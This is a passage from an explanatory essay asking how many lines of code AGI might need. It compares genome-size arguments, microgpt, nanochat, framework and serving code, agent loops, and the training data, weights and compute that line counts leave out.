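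These results make it more believable that a short description could specify a useful brain, but the ratios are far below the roughly 600,000 that Zador's figures imply for people. Shuvaev and colleagues have reason to expect better ratios in larger networks, because the labels grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Even 10¹¹ neurons need labels of just 37 bits. No one has yet shown that a g-network can generate a working brain-sized network.

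The experiments are much less informative about learning algorithms. In the photograph task, the generated networks started with a higher score but learned no faster than networks with random weights. Results on new tasks were mixed. When the researchers generated only the first layer from photograph training, a network learning to read house numbers reached 50 percent accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied the trained layer directly. But starting from digit training slightly slowed a network learning to recognize clothes. In every case, the researchers supplied the learning algorithm themselves and did not count it as part of the artificial genome. They left optimizing wiring and learning rules together to future work.

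Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026), in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, examined both together. Their artificial genome has 54 numbers, which control how simulated chemicals spread, when cells divide and where nerve fibers grow. It produces a small network from a single cell, and the network is tested on balancing a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 time steps. Of 50,000 randomly chosen genomes, 95.3 percent produced weak networks and 1.5 percent produced nearly perfect ones.

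The researchers then let the connections change during the task according to a simple learning rule, and searched for the best settings for each network. This added only about 2 steps to the average weak network's score, but about 61 to the score of networks that were already good. The best shared setting lost 52 to 100 percent of the improvement that individual settings gave, depending on the group. At least in these tiny networks, the wiring mattered more than the learning rule, and the right rule depended on the wiring. Medvid and colleagues also cite an earlier attempt by Palm and others to pass the learning rules themselves through a bottleneck, which performed poorly.

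So far, researchers have had more success compressing innate structure than compressing the ability to learn, which is what Carmack's estimate is about.

### Counting the cell

The 54 numbers take up 432 bytes at eight bytes each, about as much as 11 lines of code. The simulator that turns them into a network needs code for diffusion, cell division and fiber growth, which takes more than 11 lines. Counting only the genome would miss most of that program. Real DNA also needs something to interpret it.

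A commenter on the LessWrong essay *mechanisms too simple for humans to design* argued that an alien given human DNA could not build a person without knowing how to read it. Lizard DNA in a human egg would presumably fail too, because each species' DNA relies on a cell that can interpret it.

According to Mitchell and Cheney, the egg supplies proteins that start reading the DNA, and the way the chromosomes are packed determines which parts those proteins can reach. As the embryo grows, its cells make new proteins and repack the DNA, so different types of cell read the same DNA differently. But the mother's genome encoded the egg's proteins, and the embryo's own genome also contains instructions for making such proteins. The 775 MB therefore already includes the instructions for much of the machinery that reads the DNA.

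A close parallel in software is the compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can run. A compiler is often written in the language it translates. Its source code describes it completely, yet nobody can use that code without a working compiler. Similarly, an egg may add little information that is not already in DNA, even though DNA can do nothing without an egg. The alien's problem shows that a starting copy is necessary, but not how much information that copy adds.

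Physics is harder to account for. Mitchell and Cheney note that the genome does not have to encode how proteins fold, how membranes stretch or how cells stick together. These processes follow from physics, and the genome only has to steer them. A programmer imitating development would have to write code for any physics that mattered, but a programmer building AGI might find a learning algorithm that needs none of it.

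A programmer might also need less code than the genome comparison suggests. Python comes with exact arithmetic, and PyTorch adds fast matrix multiplication and automatic backpropagation, none of which evolution had ready-made. DNA in a cell and Python on a computer are very different languages, and Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable languages differ by only hundreds of bits was not about cells. Nobody knows how to convert an amount of DNA into lines of Python, so the 40 MB slice could correspond to far more than a million lines or far fewer. This weakens even the claim that the genome sets an upper limit on the code needed.

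### Evolved programs and written ones

The human genome has been available to download for years, but even if it contains a short program for intelligence, people can't run it without a cell, and they understand too little of it to rewrite it for a computer. *mechanisms too simple for humans to design* makes the general point that organisms use less code than large software projects, yet people cannot design an organism.

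Evolved code can be hard to read even when it is short, as the protein RHEB illustrates. Its 184 amino acids correspond to 552 base pairs, or 138 bytes before compression, about as much as three and a half lines of code. A programmer can usually work out what three lines do by reading them with the functions they call. RHEB's sequence does not list the molecules it interacts with or its effects, which depend on how molecules fit together. AlphaFold has since made it possible to predict the shapes of most proteins from their sequences, but knowing a protein's shape is not enough to work out everything it does in a living brain.

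The genome may be the wrong thing to compare with source code. Mitchell and Cheney liken it to a neural network, with genes as the units and the strength of their effects on one another as the weights. Evolution is then the training process, and DNA stores the result. Carmack left weights out of his line count. If much of the brain's 40 MB consists of values that evolution tuned by trial and error, he would have to leave those out too, and the part comparable to source code could be very small.

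That would make a short program more plausible, but some process would still have to find the tuned values. 40 MB can hold ten million four-byte values, far fewer than the roughly 175 billion weights of GPT-3. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find its values, and the genome's size doesn't show how quickly a short learning algorithm could find equally good ones.

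## How long are the programs that train today's AI models?

Carmack's second piece of evidence is easier to check than the genome, because people can count the lines in published programs. He told Dallas Innovates that GPT-3, Imagen and AlphaFold each took thousands of lines of source code, "not even tens of thousands". Published code supports his claim for language models, whose core fits in a few hundred lines. For AlphaFold, counts range from about 2,000 to about 50,000 lines, depending on the version and who is counting. Outsiders can't check Imagen, because Google did not release its code.

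### GPT-2 and AlphaFold

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's code either, and Carmack gave no source for his count. The best public substitute is the code for GPT-2, the model before it. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights and the code that runs them, but not the code that trained them. GPT-3 uses almost the same network at a much larger size. *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* (2023) rebuilds GPT-2's network in 60 lines of Python, which load OpenAI's weights and generate text. RStudio's *GPT-2 from scratch with torch* (2023) uses fewer than 250 lines of the language R on top of a framework. Both counts cover only the network, whereas GPT-3's training code also had to divide the work among many processors.

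AlphaFold's length is harder to establish. Museum of Code's *alphafold_2018*, an automated analysis, counts 1,756 lines in 33 files for the first version, in code that loads trained weights and makes predictions. The blog post *AlphaFold 2 is here* described the 2021 release of the much more accurate AlphaFold 2 as "several thousand lines of code". But Hayduk (2026), in *The Annotated AlphaFold2*, puts DeepMind's full implementation at about 50,000 lines, without explaining the count. Hayduk's own version, written to be readable, covers about 95 percent of the published method in about 8,000 lines.

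These totals cover different things. DeepMind (2021) released source code, a trained model and a script for making predictions. Its documentation, which Galaxy Australia's *AlphaFold* (2022) reproduces, describes the package as the inference pipeline, meaning the part that uses a trained model. Hayduk's version can also train a model, but it needs the protein's evolutionary relatives as input, whereas DeepMind's system finds them by searching four sequence databases with two existing search tools. If 50,000 is right for DeepMind's code, Carmack was wrong about AlphaFold as DeepMind wrote it, but still right about the core code, since 8,000 lines are enough for nearly the whole method.

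AlphaFold's network has a narrower job than GPT-2's but takes more code, because its designers built in a lot of knowledge about proteins. It keeps one table for the related sequences and another for every pair of amino acids, and its geometric calculations give the same answer however the molecule is turned. GPT-2's network processes all its input as a sequence of symbols. Making either network larger adds almost no code. AlphaFold 2 passes its data through 48 blocks of the same design, each with its own weights, but Hayduk's code defines the block once and reads the number 48 from a settings file.

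### A language model in 154 lines

Karpathy's microgpt, the 200-line program from February 2026, is short enough to take apart completely. Without blank lines and comments, 154 lines remain.

| Part | Lines | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 4 | Load three standard Python modules and fix the random numbers |
| Dataset | 7 | Download and shuffle 32,033 first names |
| Tokenizer | 4 | Turn letters into numbers |
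| Automatic backpropagation | 38 | Work out how each weight affects the error |
| Parameters | 16 | Set the network's size and fill it with random weights |
| Network | 44 | Turn the letters so far into a score for each possible next letter |
| Loss | 5 | Measure the error |
| Optimizer | 11 | Adjust the weights |
| Rest of the training loop | 11 | Pick a name, run the steps in order and print progress |
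| Sampling | 14 | Invent new names |

The tokenizer gives each of the 26 letters a number and adds one more symbol to mark where a name starts and stops. The network looks up 16 numbers for the current letter and 16 for its position in the name, and adds the two lists together. Next comes attention, the step in which the network draws on earlier letters. From each letter's list it computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the current query with the keys of all the letters so far, turns the results into proportions $\alpha$ that sum to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions:

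$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_s e^{\,q \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. For example, if the current letter is the second "m" in "emma", its query might match the key of a recent vowel, and the mixture would then give more weight to that vowel's value. The program does this four times in parallel, each time on four numbers. A small two-layer network then processes the result, and a final table of weights converts it into 27 scores, one per symbol.

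The loss is the cross-entropy again, $-\log p$ when the network gives the correct next symbol a probability of $p$. Backpropagation then finds each weight's gradient $g$, the $\partial C/\partial w$ of Nielsen's digit reader. That program subtracted a multiple of the gradient and left it there. microgpt uses a method called Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight $w$, one of recent gradients and one of their squares:

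$$
\begin{aligned}
m &\leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g \\
v &\leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2 \\
w &\leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}
\end{aligned}
$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ makes the steps about the same size for weights with small gradients as for weights with large ones. The program also corrects both averages for having started at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. To invent a name, the program feeds the start symbol into the network, draws a letter at random according to the network's probabilities, feeds that letter back in, and repeats this until it draws the stop symbol.

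Training takes about a minute on a laptop. The loss starts near 3.3, equivalent to guessing evenly among 27 symbols, and falls to about 2.37, equivalent to guessing evenly among 11. The trained model generates invented names such as "karai" and "vialan", along with real ones such as "anton" and "lara". It has only 4,192 weights and can do nothing else. The same code could be used to train a model that imitates city names or short poems by replacing the file of first names.

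An earlier version had 243 lines. *The Illustrated MicroGPT* quotes Karpathy announcing that he had found a simpler way to write the backpropagation: "Surely this is it now!" Even for a well-understood algorithm, an expert who was trying hard to be brief first published a program a fifth longer than necessary.

### A chatbot in 8,304

Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) is a small but complete program for building a chatbot like ChatGPT. It trains a tokenizer, trains a model on web text and then on conversations, and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from their scores. It also tests the model and provides a web page for chatting with it. The October 2025 version has 8,304 lines in 44 files. This seems to overstate the amount of code, since Karpathy's command for packaging the project includes documentation, blank lines and comments and gives nearly the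 same total. The files contain 333,989 characters, or about 40 per line, which matches the rough rate of 40 bytes per line. Most of the code is Python that relies on PyTorch (Willison, *nanochat*, 2025).

Training the smallest chatbot takes about four hours on eight rented GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, and costs about $100. The chatbot can hold a simple conversation, which Karpathy compares to talking with a kindergartener. It scored 31.5 percent on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing would get 25 percent. It solved 8.5 percent of a set of short programming exercises. On grade-school math problems, it scored 4.6 percent before reinforcement learning and 7.6 percent after.

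An $800 version, with 1.9 billion weights and 33 hours of training, outperforms GPT-2 but falls far short of GPT-5. To get from the $100 model to one about as good as GPT-2, Karpathy told readers to change three commands so that they download more text, set the number of layers to 26, and give each GPU smaller batches. Fortune (2025) reports that at around $1,000 such a model becomes much more coherent and can solve simple math and coding problems.

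The better chatbot therefore comes from almost the same code as the worse one, which fits Carmack's view that greater ability need not require more code. But it also weakens his extrapolation that AGI would need about ten times as many lines as the systems of 2022. If a program's length is such a weak guide to what the trained model can do, then the length of today's programs is poor evidence of how many lines the missing abilities would take, which might be two hundred or two hundred thousand.

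nanochat has grown since. A guide to the code, also called *Nanochat*, puts the 2026 version at about 15,000 lines of Python. It trains a model slightly better than GPT-2 in 99 minutes for about $48, while the original took 168 hours and about $43,000 in 2019. In October 2025 nanochat needed about 12 hours to reach that standard. So the code nearly doubled while training became about seven times faster, and the model at the end was no abler. Wang (2026) describes one of the additions, about 150 lines that let the GPUs calculate with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process. The equivalent code in torchao, a general-purpose library, runs to about 2,000 lines.

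### Frameworks, training and serving

PyTorch does what microgpt's 38 lines of backpropagation do, and much more. Sokrates' *pytorch / pytorch* (2022), an automated count from January 2022, found 1,190,840 lines of main code and another 476,501 lines of tests. Factory's *PyTorch overview*, an undated machine-generated guide, gives figures that add up to about 1.87 million lines, excluding code from other projects. TensorFlow, Google's framework, is larger. An undated Open Hub count found 4,382,170 lines, excluding 1.6 million blank and comment lines.

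A forum answer to the question *How many lines of code does PyTorch consist of?* gives only 220,718. The project may have been smaller at the time, but the method can also undercount. It passes a list of files to a standard line-counting command. If the list is too long, the computer splits it into batches and prints a total for each, so anyone who reads only the last total misses most of the code.

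PyTorch is long largely because it does so many things. *Source lines of code*, by the makers of the smaller rival OpenNN, attributes its length to a general-purpose engine with many mathematical operations and a system for choosing among different versions of them. Each operation needs fast code for each kind of chip, and a single model uses only a fraction of the total. PyTorch also relies on Nvidia's libraries for matrix arithmetic on Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia distributes the main ones only in compiled form, so outsiders can't count their lines.

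Large models also need code that splits them up. Adam stores two averages for each weight, and training needs the weight itself and its gradient as well. At four bytes per number, GPT-3's 175 billion weights would need

$$175 \times 10^9 \times 4 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 2.8 \text{ terabytes}$$

The numbers stored while training GPT-3 would fill the memory of 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, not counting working space. Baseten describes open software that divides these numbers among GPUs, so that each holds a share and fetches the rest when needed. microgpt has no code for this. Its algorithm would be the same for GPT-3, but no single GPU could run it at that size.

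The core of serving, or answering users with a trained model, is sampling, which takes 14 lines in microgpt. vLLM is the most widely used open program for serving. Luu (2026) reports in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* that it supports more than 1,000 model designs and 600 types of processor, and that its developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day. Luu says this breadth also makes vLLM hard to keep stable. Factory's guide to vLLM's files lists separate required packages for five hardware platforms, along with benchmarks and an automatic testing system. Other serving code handles many requests at once, stores weights in fewer bits, or guesses several words ahead and checks them together. A laboratory that ran one model for one user on one kind of chip could do without nearly all of this code.

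### Agents

Many current systems wrap the model in another program. An agent is a language model with software around it that lets it act, for instance by running commands on a computer. The central loop is very short:

```python
def run_agent(task):
    history = [task]
    while True:
        reply = model(history)
        command = find_command(reply)
        if command is None:          # nothing left to run
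            return reply
        result = subprocess.run(command, shell=True,
                                capture_output=True, text=True)
        history += [reply, result.stdout]
```

The model receives the task and outputs a command. The program runs the command, adds the result to the history, and sends the whole history back to the model. A usable coding agent also needs code to handle errors, stop commands that hang, and keep the history from growing too long, which might bring the program to about a hundred lines, but all the knowledge of how to program is in the model.

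But some agents are very long. The blog post *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects* puts OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people can reach through messaging apps, at about half a million lines, and a rival called NanoClaw at about 500. In February 2026 Karpathy, quoted by Willison, put NanoClaw's core engine at about 4,000 lines. The two NanoClaw figures may cover different files or versions, but either is less than a hundredth of OpenClaw's length.

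Much of OpenClaw's code connects it to other services, such as Telegram, WhatsApp and Gmail. NanoClaw starts with few connections. When a user wants Telegram, the AI model adds the code to that user's copy, so the program people download is much shorter than the one they eventually run. The blog post's author considers this a bad tradeoff. When somebody found a flaw that let a malicious website take over OpenClaw, its developers could fix it in one place, but every copy of NanoClaw is slightly different, and any of them might have a similar flaw.

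Better models could make some of this code unnecessary. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, complained at the launch that the industry had been held up "by people writing connectors". A model that can operate a screen can fill in a form or a spreadsheet without special code for each. Carmack made a similar criticism in 2023 of Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, in which each new ability took more code, as in a payroll system. He told Dallas Innovates that thousands of programmers were adding abilities to such assistants, and that the work of stitching them together would end up as "throw-away programming".

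### GPT-6 Astra

At the same briefing, on September 3, 2026, Brockman said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, as Axios reported that day in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He expected people to look back in a few years and date the creation of AGI to about that time, adding, "I think it might be about this model."

Greg Brockman's claim that AGI has arrived was a personal judgment about a loosely defined term. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported that AI experts questioned Brockman's claim.

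Even if Brockman is right, outsiders can't test the estimates by counting Astra's lines, because OpenAI sells access to the model without publishing its source code. Karpathy, who used to work at OpenAI, provides some indirect evidence. He left well before Astra, but his description of commercial models in 2026 is close to microgpt. He lists a few extra components, such as better ways to represent a word's position and layers that send each word to only some of the weights, but says the overall structure of alternating attention and small networks has survived. If that holds for Astra, the code that defines its network is probably short, however long the software that trained it and now serves it may be.

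### Capability, speed and scale

Some of the code in a production system makes the model more capable. This includes the code for the network, the loss and the optimizer, the code that filters and mixes the training data, and the code for later training, such as the reinforcement learning that raised nanochat's math score by two-thirds. It also includes an agent's loop, without which a model could suggest a command but not run it. The rest of the code mostly serves other purposes.

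| Job | Short version | Long version | What the extra code mainly adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation and arithmetic | 38 lines in microgpt | 1.19 million lines in PyTorch (2022), for this and much else | Speed, and support for many operations and chips |
| Checking that the software works | No tests in microgpt | 476,501 lines of tests in PyTorch (2022) | Reliability |
| Calculating with 8-bit numbers | About 150 lines in nanochat | About 2,000 lines in torchao | Support for more uses |
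| Generating text | 14 lines in microgpt | vLLM | Speed, many users at once, more chips and models |
| Personal assistant | About 500 or 4,000 lines in NanoClaw | About 500,000 lines in OpenClaw | Ready-made connections to other services |

Karpathy's view that everything else "is just efficiency" is fair as a statement about the algorithm, but efficiency decides which models anyone can actually train. In its minute on a laptop, microgpt learns from about 7,000 symbols. By the usual rule of six arithmetic operations per weight per symbol, it performs about 3 million useful operations a second. The $100 chatbot took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, so at microgpt's speed it would take

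$$\frac{4 \times 10^{19}}{3 \times 10^{6}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{13} \text{ seconds} \approx 420{,}000 \text{ years}$$

nanochat does it in four hours. Much of the difference comes from better hardware, but a program needs something like PyTorch to make use of that hardware. Without the million lines, the short program would still be correct, and nobody would live to see it hold a conversation.

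Carmack can leave the framework out of his figure because it already exists and anyone can use it for free. He told Dallas Innovates that the tools of deep learning would "almost certainly" be enough to reach AGI. If the missing ideas require computation that existing frameworks run slowly, somebody will first have to write fast code for it. This risk is greater for Chollet's plan than for Carmack's, because searching through many small symbolic programs involves much less of the matrix multiplication that PyTorch and GPUs do best. Chollet's 10,000 lines might therefore have to include a fast search engine.

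## What does the line count leave out?

Much of what goes into a trained model isn't code, as Carmack acknowledged on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that the entire code for AGI would "easily fit on a thumb drive", so anyone could steal it. But he added that the thief would still have to build the right data center and have "the right kind of life experience curriculum" before the system was worth anything.

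Besides its core code, a trained model depends on libraries, training data, practice tasks with some way of scoring them, feedback from people, settings that engineers found by experiment, and computing hardware. Training uses all of these to produce the weights.

### The ingredients of Kimi K3

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per weight. The files are this small because, according to NVIDIA, Moonshot used a four-bit format for the weights in the later stages of training.

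Suppose that K3's core code runs to 10,000 lines, which is more than the whole of nanochat. At 40 bytes a line,

$$\frac{1.56 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes of weights}}{4 \times 10^{5} \text{ bytes of code}} \approx 3.9 \text{ million}$$

The code in this comparison is roughly 130 times as long as the code for Nielsen's digit reader, while the weights take up about 8 million times as much space. The ratio of the weights' size to the code's size is only about 60 for Nielsen's program. Here it would be 1.3 million even if the code were 30,000 lines long.

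Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used for K3, but figures for other models give an idea. Developers count data in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's report on an earlier Moonshot model, gives 15.5 trillion tokens, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives about 15.1 trillion for an unrelated open model. At four bytes of text per token, a typical rate for English, 15.5 trillion tokens come to 62 TB. Token counts, like line counts, depend on how the text is divided. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens for a model whose tokenizer can merge several words into one token, and estimates that other tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion.

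If K3 also learned from 15.5 trillion tokens, we can estimate the computation. In most of its layers, the model sends each token to only 16 of 896 small networks, so about 104 billion weights are active at a time, according to Moonshot AI's model card. By the rule of six operations per active weight per token,

$$6 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.55 \times 10^{13}) \approx 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

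The eight GPUs that train the $100 version of nanochat in four hours would need about 110 years to train Kimi K3. Moonshot needed many more GPUs, and more code to coordinate them. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company released three pieces of training infrastructure along with the weights.

Text is only part of what a model learns from. Kimi K2 also went through reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. Somebody has to build such environments, fill them with tasks and decide what counts as success. People also write example answers for chatbots to imitate, or judge which of two answers is better. Carmack imagined something similar for his toddler-like AGI, with a specialist in child development doing "the good boy, bad boy sort of thing".

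Part of the scoring could belong in the core code. Carmack thought that a general learner would need an overall reward, beyond the scores for separate tasks, to make it curious and lead it to set goals. He suspected that finding this "master reward" might be one of the half-dozen missing ideas. The reward might take only a few lines of code, even if the practice tasks required a warehouse of computers.

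A line count includes the settings a programmer finally chose but not the failed runs that came before. Settings take up almost no space in the code, but a bad one can ruin a model, as Nielsen's learning rate of 100 did, and finding good ones can take a lot of work. The developers of K2-Horizon ran small-scale experiments before choosing the batch sizes, learning rates and other settings for their full-size models. Carmack told Fridman that he had bought a quarter-million-dollar computer expecting to write highly optimized code for it, but 90 percent of what he did was run four copies of an experiment with different settings.

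| Ingredient | Example | Do the short estimates count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Core code | 0.4 MB, if K3's runs to 10,000 lines | Yes |
| Libraries | PyTorch, over a million lines | No |
| Training data | 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2, about 62 TB | No |
| Tasks and rewards | Kimi K2's real and synthetic environments | Perhaps a general reward rule, but not the tasks |
| Human feedback | People's example answers and ratings | No |
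| Settings | K2-Horizon's batch sizes and learning rates | The chosen values, but not the experiments behind them |
| Hardware | Enough for about 10²⁵ operations | No |
| Weights | 1.56 TB for K3 | No |

### Deleting the weights

It may look like cheating to leave 1.56 TB out of a program's length. One way to decide whether the weights should count is to imagine deleting them. As with Nielsen's digit reader, a second run of the same code on the same data, with the same settings and the same starting point for the random numbers (the seed), would bring them back, so they need not count as extra program. In terms of description length,

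$$K(\text{weights} \mid \text{data}) \le |\text{code}| + |\text{settings}| + |\text{seed}| + c$$

where $c$ covers the libraries. Everything on the right is small compared with a large model's weights. Anyone who counts the data and then adds the weights is counting much of the same information twice.

But the inequality holds only for someone who has the data. Moonshot has not released K3's training data, so outsiders who lost the 1.56 TB could not rebuild the model even with all of its code. Anyone who claims that AGI needs only 10,000 lines therefore has to specify what data the code would be given.

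Repeating a training run can produce different weights, because computers round their results and the order of additions can change the sum. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. GPUs often add numbers in whatever order they become available, and these tiny differences grow over a long run. The second model would probably be as good as the first. Engineers can usually force a fixed order if they accept slower training.

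People also intervene during training. The developers of K2-Horizon changed the data mixture partway through training their largest model, phasing in the new mixture over 1,000 steps. At the end of this stage, they averaged four saved copies of the weights, taken 1,500 steps apart. Anyone repeating the run would need a record of these decisions, but it would be only a few lines long.

A model that starts from another model's weights is harder to account for. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes transplanting part of an older model, Solar Open 1, into the new one before training it on about 12 trillion tokens. Regenerating Solar Open 2 from scratch would also require the older model's code and data. Reinforcement learning in real environments raises a similar problem because a website, for example, may respond differently next time. Reproducing the training would require saving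 the website's responses, which would then count as training data.

### Measuring what a model learns

How well a model predicts is a better measure of how much it has learned than its file size, since a network full of random weights takes up just as much space. Schmidhuber explained to Fridman how prediction reduces the data that must be stored, using the example of Johannes Kepler, who found that the planets move in ellipses. Once a rule predicts where a planet will be, people can store the rule and its errors instead of every observation in full.

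A learning program can compress data in the same way while it is still learning. Suppose one computer sends another a string of letters, each either A or B, and both run the same program to predict the next letter. The better the prediction, the fewer bits the sender needs to confirm or correct it. If the program gave the actual letter a probability of $p$, the cost is

$$\ell = -\log_2 p \text{ bits}$$

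This is the cross-entropy loss again, measured in bits. For the string AAAAAAAA, suppose the program estimates the probability that the next letter is A as the number of As so far plus one, divided by the number of letters so far plus two.

| Letter | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 6/7 | 7/8 | 8/9 |
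| Loss in bits | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The losses add up to about 3.2 bits, compared with 8 bits for a program that never learned. After the eighth letter the program puts the probability of A at 9/10, which would cost 0.15 bits a letter. If it had known that much from the start, all eight letters would have cost only 1.2 bits. The difference, about 2 bits, is a measure of what the program took from the data. In general,

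$$I = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(\ell_t - \ell_{\text{final}}\right)$$

The final loss has to be subtracted because some data is unpredictable. A program that read many fair coin tosses, for example, would learn almost nothing, and its loss would stay at about one bit per toss throughout.

Karpathy's microgpt shows that a model's file can be much larger than the amount of information the model learned. Its loss fell from about 4.8 bits per symbol to about 3.4 over roughly 7,000 symbols. One way to measure what it learned is to add up, over all the symbols, how far the loss was above its final level. Even if the whole improvement had come at the end of training, that sum would be only about 9,400 bits, or 1.2 kilobytes. The model's 4,192 weights take up 34 kilobytes at eight bytes each, so by this measure at least 96 percent of the file holds no learned information.

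If Kimi K2's loss averaged a tenth of a bit per token above its final level, which is only a guess, the excess over 15.5 trillion tokens would total 1.55 trillion bits, or about 190 gigabytes. That is much less than K2's trillion weights would take up at a byte each, but nearly 500,000 times as much as 10,000 lines of code. Even after a generous discount for padding, almost all the information in a large model comes from its data.

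### Code that other people wrote

Libraries differ from the other omissions because they are program text. Schmidhuber accepted Fridman's objection that his few lines depended on inherited work. But he added that earlier thinkers had simplified the problem so much "that now we have a chance to do the final step", which he expected to be simple. His claim is therefore about how much remains to be added to existing knowledge, which is more modest than claiming that intelligence needs only a few lines from scratch.

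Telmo Menezes raised the same objection to Carmack's estimate in *The code for AGI will be simple* (2022), an email discussion started by John Clark. Menezes agreed with Carmack "in a sense", but wrote that a few lines of modern Python draw on decades of other programmers' work, and asked how many lines there were in Linux, the operating system that much of the world's software runs on. Clark took this as a sign of progress. He replied that machines have helped people write programs for decades, so nobody has to program in 0s and 1s any more.

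Carmack would probably not dispute any of this. He told Fridman that people can now import a few libraries and build programs that nobody could have written ten years earlier. He also complained about how much his own Python depended on libraries. A loop written directly in Python can be thousands of times slower, perhaps a million times slower, than the same calculation on a GPU, so he had to use a library for the heavy computation.

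The line count leaves out the operating system and libraries that the code depends on. This omission refutes the claim that AGI would take only 10,000 lines of human effort, but it is much weaker evidence that the learning algorithm is long. A payroll system also runs on Linux, so Linux's length has little to do with how complicated intelligence is. PyTorch is more specialized and includes ready-made versions of methods that took AI researchers years to find, such as attention and Adam. But microgpt contains both, along with backpropagation, in 154 lines with no framework. Apart from general-purpose arithmetic, a learning algorithm needs only a small part of these libraries.

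### A billion frames

Data is the largest omission, but Carmack argued at a fireside chat about his company that demonstrating AGI would not take all the data on the internet if the algorithm were right. He said that a year of life is a billion frames of video at 30 frames per second, which fits on a thumb drive, and that a one-year-old is plainly conscious and intelligent.

His count of frames is about right:

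$$30 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 = 946{,}080{,}000$$

They fit, as Carmack claims, if the thumb drive is large and the picture is poor. A 1 TB drive has room for about 1,060 bytes per frame. Without compression, that is enough for a gray image of about 32 by 32 pixels, barely larger than Nielsen's handwritten digits. Successive frames are nearly the same, so video compression could give a small, blurry but watchable picture at this rate. High-definition video at 5 million bits a second would take about 20 TB. Babies sleep for roughly half the day, so leaving out sleep could halve the storage needed in either case.

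Kimi K2's 62 TB of text is about 60 times what the 1 TB drive holds, but only about three times the high-definition version. Counting words instead of bytes gives a very different result. At three-quarters of a word per token, the text's 15.5 trillion tokens are nearly 12 trillion words. Even at a generous 10 million words a year, a child would need more than a million years to hear that many.

The contents of the training data matter too. Karpathy said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that current models learn by imitating people and what they have put on the internet. That text includes proofs, computer programs and careful explanations, so people have already done much of the thinking. A year of video from a baby's point of view contains very little of this. Today's models show that short core code can produce impressive abilities when it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, but that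 doesn't establish that it would do the same with a thumb drive of video.

Some researchers have tried smaller amounts of data. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video and transcribed speech from a camera that one child had worn at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. At 30 frames a second, that is less than 1 percent of Carmack's billion frames. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62 percent of the time, while guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 12. The best models have done well at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Neither project produced anything like a one-year-old's general ability to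 learn.

AI systems have often needed far more experience than people do to learn to act. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. It first imitated 971,000 games between people, or about 18.5 years of nonstop play at ten minutes a game. It then needed 60,000 years' worth of practice against versions of itself to reach the level of the best human players.

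The comparison with a baby also leaves out two things that a thumb drive can't hold. A baby starts with a brain that evolution has already organized, as Zador argued. It also acts on the world and sees what happens, such as by pushing a cup in a different direction, whereas a recording shows the same fall whatever the viewer does. Carmack's answer in 2022 was simulation. He told Fridman that a virtual world could provide much of the value of the real one, and that anyone who insisted on a physical robot was tying "a huge weight to their ankles". He wondered whether his system should watch *Sesame Street* directly or on a virtual television in a virtual room.

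Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes Carmack's later work on a robot that plays a real Atari console by watching the screen through a camera and moving a joystick. Carmack argued that researchers had become too comfortable with turn-based simulations. A simulated game can wait while the program chooses its next action, but a real console keeps running.

If Carmack is right about data, the missing ideas must make the system general and let it learn from about as much experience as a child gets. He made the claim conditional on having the correct algorithm, and nobody has yet found one that meets both requirements. The code for AGI might still be short if it met only the first, but the training data would take up much more storage.

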